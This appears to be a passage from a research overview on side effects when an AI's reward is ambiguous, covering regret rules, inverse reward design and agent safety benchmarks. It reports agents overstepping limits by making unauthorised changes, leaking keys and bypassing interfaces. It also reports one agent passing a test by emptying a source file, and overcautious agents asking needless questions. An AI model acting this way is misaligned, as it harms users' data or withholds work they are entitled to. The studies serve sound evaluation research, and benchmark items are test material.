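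Minimax regret still depends on the relative scale of the two rewards. If interference lowered her reward by 12 instead of 4, the largest regret of intervening would be 12 and the robot would stand by. The averaging rule also depends on this scale, and its threshold for p would rise from 0.29 to 0.55. An observer can put the two readings on one scale with the further assumption that her choices are equally noisy under both. Even then, her behaviour in the corridor could not establish the figure of 4, because she made no choice about interference there.

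One way to remove the scale is to divide each regret by the difference between the best and worst possible results under that reading. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls this proportional regret. In the cat example, it makes the two actions equally bad, because each is the worst possible choice under one of the readings. Tossing a coin gives an expected proportional regret of a half under either reading. The thesis proves that without any way to learn the true reward, every policy loses at least half its value in the worst case. It also shows that later information often doesn't help much if the agent must first make an irreversible decision, as it must when a vase is about to fall.

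Asking has a regret of 1 under both readings, so it is the best choice by minimax regret with either scoring. By the worst-case rule, asking is best with the second scoring, but standing by is still best with the first, where asking could end at −1.

Adding an option can also change which of the existing options minimax regret selects, even when the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the robot can't ask but can leave the room. A woman who dislikes interference would value that at 8, while a woman who wants the vase would lose 3, since nobody would help her sweep up. The largest regrets are now 12 for intervening, 10 for standing by and 13 for leaving, so the robot stands by. Without the option to leave, it would have intervened. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives an example with three decisions in which the rule ranks y above x, z above y and x above z when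 they are compared in pairs.

Researchers still use the rule despite this. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to a set of candidate reward functions in IRL. Regan and Boutilier had already pointed out that the set could come from observed behaviour, and they also used regret to decide what to ask. The robot asks yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" It asks about the rewards for which an answer could most reduce its largest regret. The designer can phrase each question as a choice between a certain result and a gamble.

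Such questions can bring back the ambiguity they are meant to remove. A woman who wants her vase to stay whole might say that walking the short way is worth −2.197 because she is thinking of the vase, and the robot would record an act penalty. Regan and Boutilier warn that people may confuse immediate reward with long-term value like this, and say that their model doesn't deal with the problem. A question about the empty spot would be safer, since there is no vase there for her to think of.

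### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A robot may also have to act on a reward that a designer wrote down without thinking of vases at all. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat such a reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They call the stated reward a *proxy* and assume that the designer tested it in a training environment. A proxy is more probable the better the behaviour it produces there, judged by the true reward:

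P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible true reward. An exact calculation would have to include every proxy the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in training if it followed the proxy, then runs ordinary IRL as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

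Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example is a robot that Alice, an engineer, trains on dirt paths and grass, and that later meets lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the proxy reward gives no evidence about which weight is right. Suppose the robot begins with equal odds on −10, 0 and +10 for crossing a square of lava. Seeing the proxy leaves those odds unchanged. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised the average would cross the lava to save a step. They therefore use a worst-case rule, under which the robot draws a sample of possible rewards and chooses the path that does best under the least favourable of them. With this rule, the robot treats lava as −10 and goes round it.

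This runs into the problem of the arbitrary zero, which the paper discusses in an appendix. If a designer happens to encode two actions so that the second always scores zero, a worst-case robot will take the second unless the first is better under every reward in the sample. The researchers tried three ways of giving all the sampled rewards a common zero:

- They set the value of the starting state to zero.
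- They set the average of what the robot would have met in training to zero.
- They subtracted from each path's score a soft maximum over all the paths available, so that the score became the logarithm of the probability that a softmax agent with that reward would take the path.

For the cat and the vase, the first method scores an intact vase as 0 and a broken one as −10, so the robot intervenes. Under the two readings, the third method scores intervening at about 0 and −4.02, and standing by at about −10 and −0.02. These scores are almost exactly the regrets with a minus sign, so the robot intervenes again. If the designer instead assigned zero to whatever happens when the robot does nothing, the robot would stand by. Choosing the zero therefore raises the same question as choosing the baseline for a side-effect penalty. In the researchers' comparison, the training average worked best.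 They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. In a harder version, it had only 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer had fitted the proxy reward to examples of dirt, grass and target squares. Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava in a much smaller share of runs than robots that took the proxy literally, except where the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted every square into one of the three familiar terrains. All the methods did worse there, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

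Another test resembles the battery experiment. Two sensors agreed about every square in training but disagreed about lava, which one sensor read as grass and the other as a target. The proxy relied on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have fitted equally well. The robot allowed for both rewards and headed for a square that both sensors identified as a target. It could do this without working out which sensor mattered, because that square was good either way. In the cat example, asking is the only option that is good under both readings.

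The method can be too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst case and has never encountered gold would avoid a pot of it for the same reason that it avoids lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to remedy this.

### Questions and corrections

Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed a method for asking such questions in 2018. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) describe it in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. The robot has a list of features of its surroundings and doesn't know which of them it may change. It first looks for a plan that changes none of the ones it is unsure about, and carries that plan out without asking if it finds one. Otherwise, it asks about a small number of features, chosen to minimise regret, and plans again. A 2020 extension also lets the robot detect when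 every plan has an unwanted side effect, and stop.

If a robot must carry a tray along the corridor and a box blocks the long way, every plan either moves the box or breaks the vase. The robot therefore asks whether it may move the box. Once it has the answer, it can act without knowing why the woman walks round the vase.

Under this method, the robot asks only when it could not otherwise complete its task. Under the averaging rule, it would often ask sooner. For example, a robot whose only task was to deliver the tray could do so without touching the vase on the shelf, so it would never ask about the cat, even if p were 0.5.

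Saisubramanian and colleagues consider a robot that doesn't know in advance which features might matter. In their example, it has to push a box across a room as fast as possible, and nobody has told it that the box will dirty the rug. The robot collects feedback, fits a model that extends the feedback to similar situations, and plans again with a separate, learned penalty for side effects. The feedback may be a penalty signal, an approval or refusal of an action, a correction or a demonstration. The robot may also explore by itself and record the penalties it incurs.

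The task still comes first. The designer sets a *slack*, the most task reward that the robot may give up to avoid side effects. This gives the user a firm limit on how much worse the robot will do its task, which the other methods the researchers review don't offer. If the short way takes 10 seconds and the long way 13, a robot with a slack of 5 seconds goes round the vase, but one with a slack of 2 walks through it, however large the learned penalty. The researchers also estimate the smallest slack that would avoid the side effect, here 3 seconds. They restrict the method to side effects that are unwelcome but not catastrophic.

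Feedback from the corridor alone would not show whether the woman objects to the movement or to the breakage, since her objections there would fit a penalty on either. Which penalty the fitted model extends to the empty spot depends on the features the designer gave it. A single objection or approval at the empty spot would do more to distinguish the two readings than a hundred in front of the vase.

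Saisubramanian and colleagues also propose changing the surroundings instead of the robot. The robot shows a person some of the paths it intends to take, and she rearranges things so that it does no damage on those paths. She might roll up the rug or put the vase in a cupboard. This protects the vase without anyone having to work out what she minds, and it works even for a robot that can't learn. In an earlier study they cite, people were generally willing to make small changes like these. The method won't help with damage that nobody foresees from the sample paths.

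### Agents that act before asking

These methods assume a robot with an explicit list of possible rewards. Many current agents are language models that operate email, files and other software, and nobody writes down a value of p for them. Researchers can still test what these agents do when a request leaves something unspecified.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. In one task, the user wants the assistant to forward a colleague's "Q3 Plan" email, but the colleague has sent two emails with that subject. Every model is instructed to ask a short question when a request is ambiguous. The researchers ran 11 models once on each task, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorised change.

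Models made a change before asking in 38.8% of runs on the 45 ambiguous tasks, compared with 8.4% on the others. The rate was highest, at 76.1%, when the ambiguity involved connected items, such as a series of meetings or a thread of emails. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 5.5% of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%, although Qwen completed slightly more tasks.

In SABench, violations are defined by the actions an agent takes. A program compares every successful change in the record of each run with the authorised list. If an agent cancels the wrong meeting and then reinstates it, both changes count against it. The program doesn't check what the agent reads, so looking through a private mailbox wouldn't count. It also doesn't count losses that the agent allows, so an agent that saw somebody else's meeting about to be deleted by mistake and did nothing would have no violations.

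The authorised lists are open to dispute. Three people who hadn't written the benchmark judged 106 possible changes without seeing the official answers. They reached no majority for yes or no on 28 of the changes, and their majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78.

A run without violations doesn't show why the agent left something alone. The agent may have respected the limits of the request, overlooked the item or been reluctant to do anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the fewest violations, but it also asked needless questions most often, on 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks. Part of its good record may therefore come from a general preference for inaction, like the one psychologists found in moral dilemmas.

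The researchers also measured how caution affects task completion by telling three models to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the office or changing anything the user hadn't named. On 115 of the riskier tasks, violations fell by 52 to 71%, but the share of completed tasks fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. For each violation avoided, the models left about 0.8 to 1.3 more tasks unfinished. If an unauthorised email is much worse than an unfinished task, the instruction is worth giving. In real use, fewer tasks would probably be lost, because a user could answer a needless question and let the agent continue, whereas in the benchmark such a question leaves the task unfinished.

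### Judging what is left at the end

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 150 programming tasks and judged only the computer's final state. In one task, the agent had to write a script that appends one file to another and that users can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. One agent achieved this by having the script empty the source file after copying it. The script passed the task's test, but a second, hidden test detected that the source file was empty.

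Four agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but completed only 37.0% without triggering the hidden test for harm. The best, GPT-5.6-Sol, did so on 44.7%. These figures don't estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary use, because the tasks were chosen from those that had already led an agent to cause harm. The researchers started with 200 ordinary tasks and had a model reword them, up to five times each, until an agent completed the task and also caused the harm. They selected 150 of the 1,046 successful rewordings. The rewordings either left out a detail or gave the agent more discretion, two techniques taken from *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). People who checked a sample of 25 selected tasks accepted 84% as fair tests of unintended harm.

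The figures show that completing a task is weak evidence of having done it safely. They also show that tasks that trip up weaker models can still trip up stronger ones, since all four agents were stronger than the models used to build the benchmark.

A test of the final state misses damage that the agent repairs before it finishes. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that widens a file's permissions and later restores them, when anybody could have opened the file in between. Each task also tests for only one kind of harm, so an agent could delete something else without lowering its score.

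| What happens to the file | Test of the agent's actions | Test of the final state |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves it alone | pass | pass |
| The agent empties it | fail | fail |
| The agent empties it, then restores it | fail | pass |
| A scheduled job empties it and the agent does nothing | pass | fail |

The two tests correspond roughly to the preferences in the vase corridor. A test of actions penalizes certain acts, while a test of the final state rewards an outcome. Neither score shows which preference the agent has. If the source file survives, the agent may have wanted to preserve it, may habitually avoid emptying files, or may have thought of another way to prevent duplicates.

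### Longer tasks and mixed checks

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as preparing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and old reports. It scores the final state of the work, and for some tasks it separately checks for side effects: leaked passwords, damaged documents, a nearly full disk, programs left running and security settings left open. In one run, an agent published a project together with a secret key it should have removed. In another, an agent noticed that the disk had about 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway.

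Most of these checks cover only the final state, so they would miss an agent that opened a security setting and closed it again. The researchers also reviewed what GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did along the way. In about 14% of 216 runs, the agents read hidden data inside a browser or application. In about a third, they bypassed the ordinary interface, for example by forcing a program to close or changing the system's configuration. The review found conduct that checks of the final state could have missed, but it can also count an act as unsafe when no harm followed.

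Agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew a few relevant facts, but some still guessed. In a visa task where the financial evidence was missing, agents in weaker runs submitted the incomplete application instead of asking the user for the evidence.

A passed check for leaked keys is especially hard to interpret here. The best agent completed only 20.6% of the tasks, so an agent may pass because it never published anything. Even an agent that finishes without leaking the key may have been protecting it, following a rule about what to publish, or working in a folder that didn't contain it.

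*OSGuard* (2026) assesses both individual actions and the final state in everyday tasks with harmless instructions. Using both checks closes some of the gaps in each, but an agent with any of the three preferences could still pass. To tell the preferences apart, researchers would have to vary the task, as psychologists varied the outcome of pressing a lever.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) already generates pairs of training tasks by adding a hazard to a working computer task. A third version could keep the risky act but remove the harm, for instance by giving the agent an exact backup of the file. If the agent has noticed the backup and still won't empty the original, its reluctance is about the act. In a fourth version, a scheduled job would be about to empty the file, and the agent would have permission to stop it. If the agent stopped the job without being told to, that would be some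 evidence that it cares whether the file survives.
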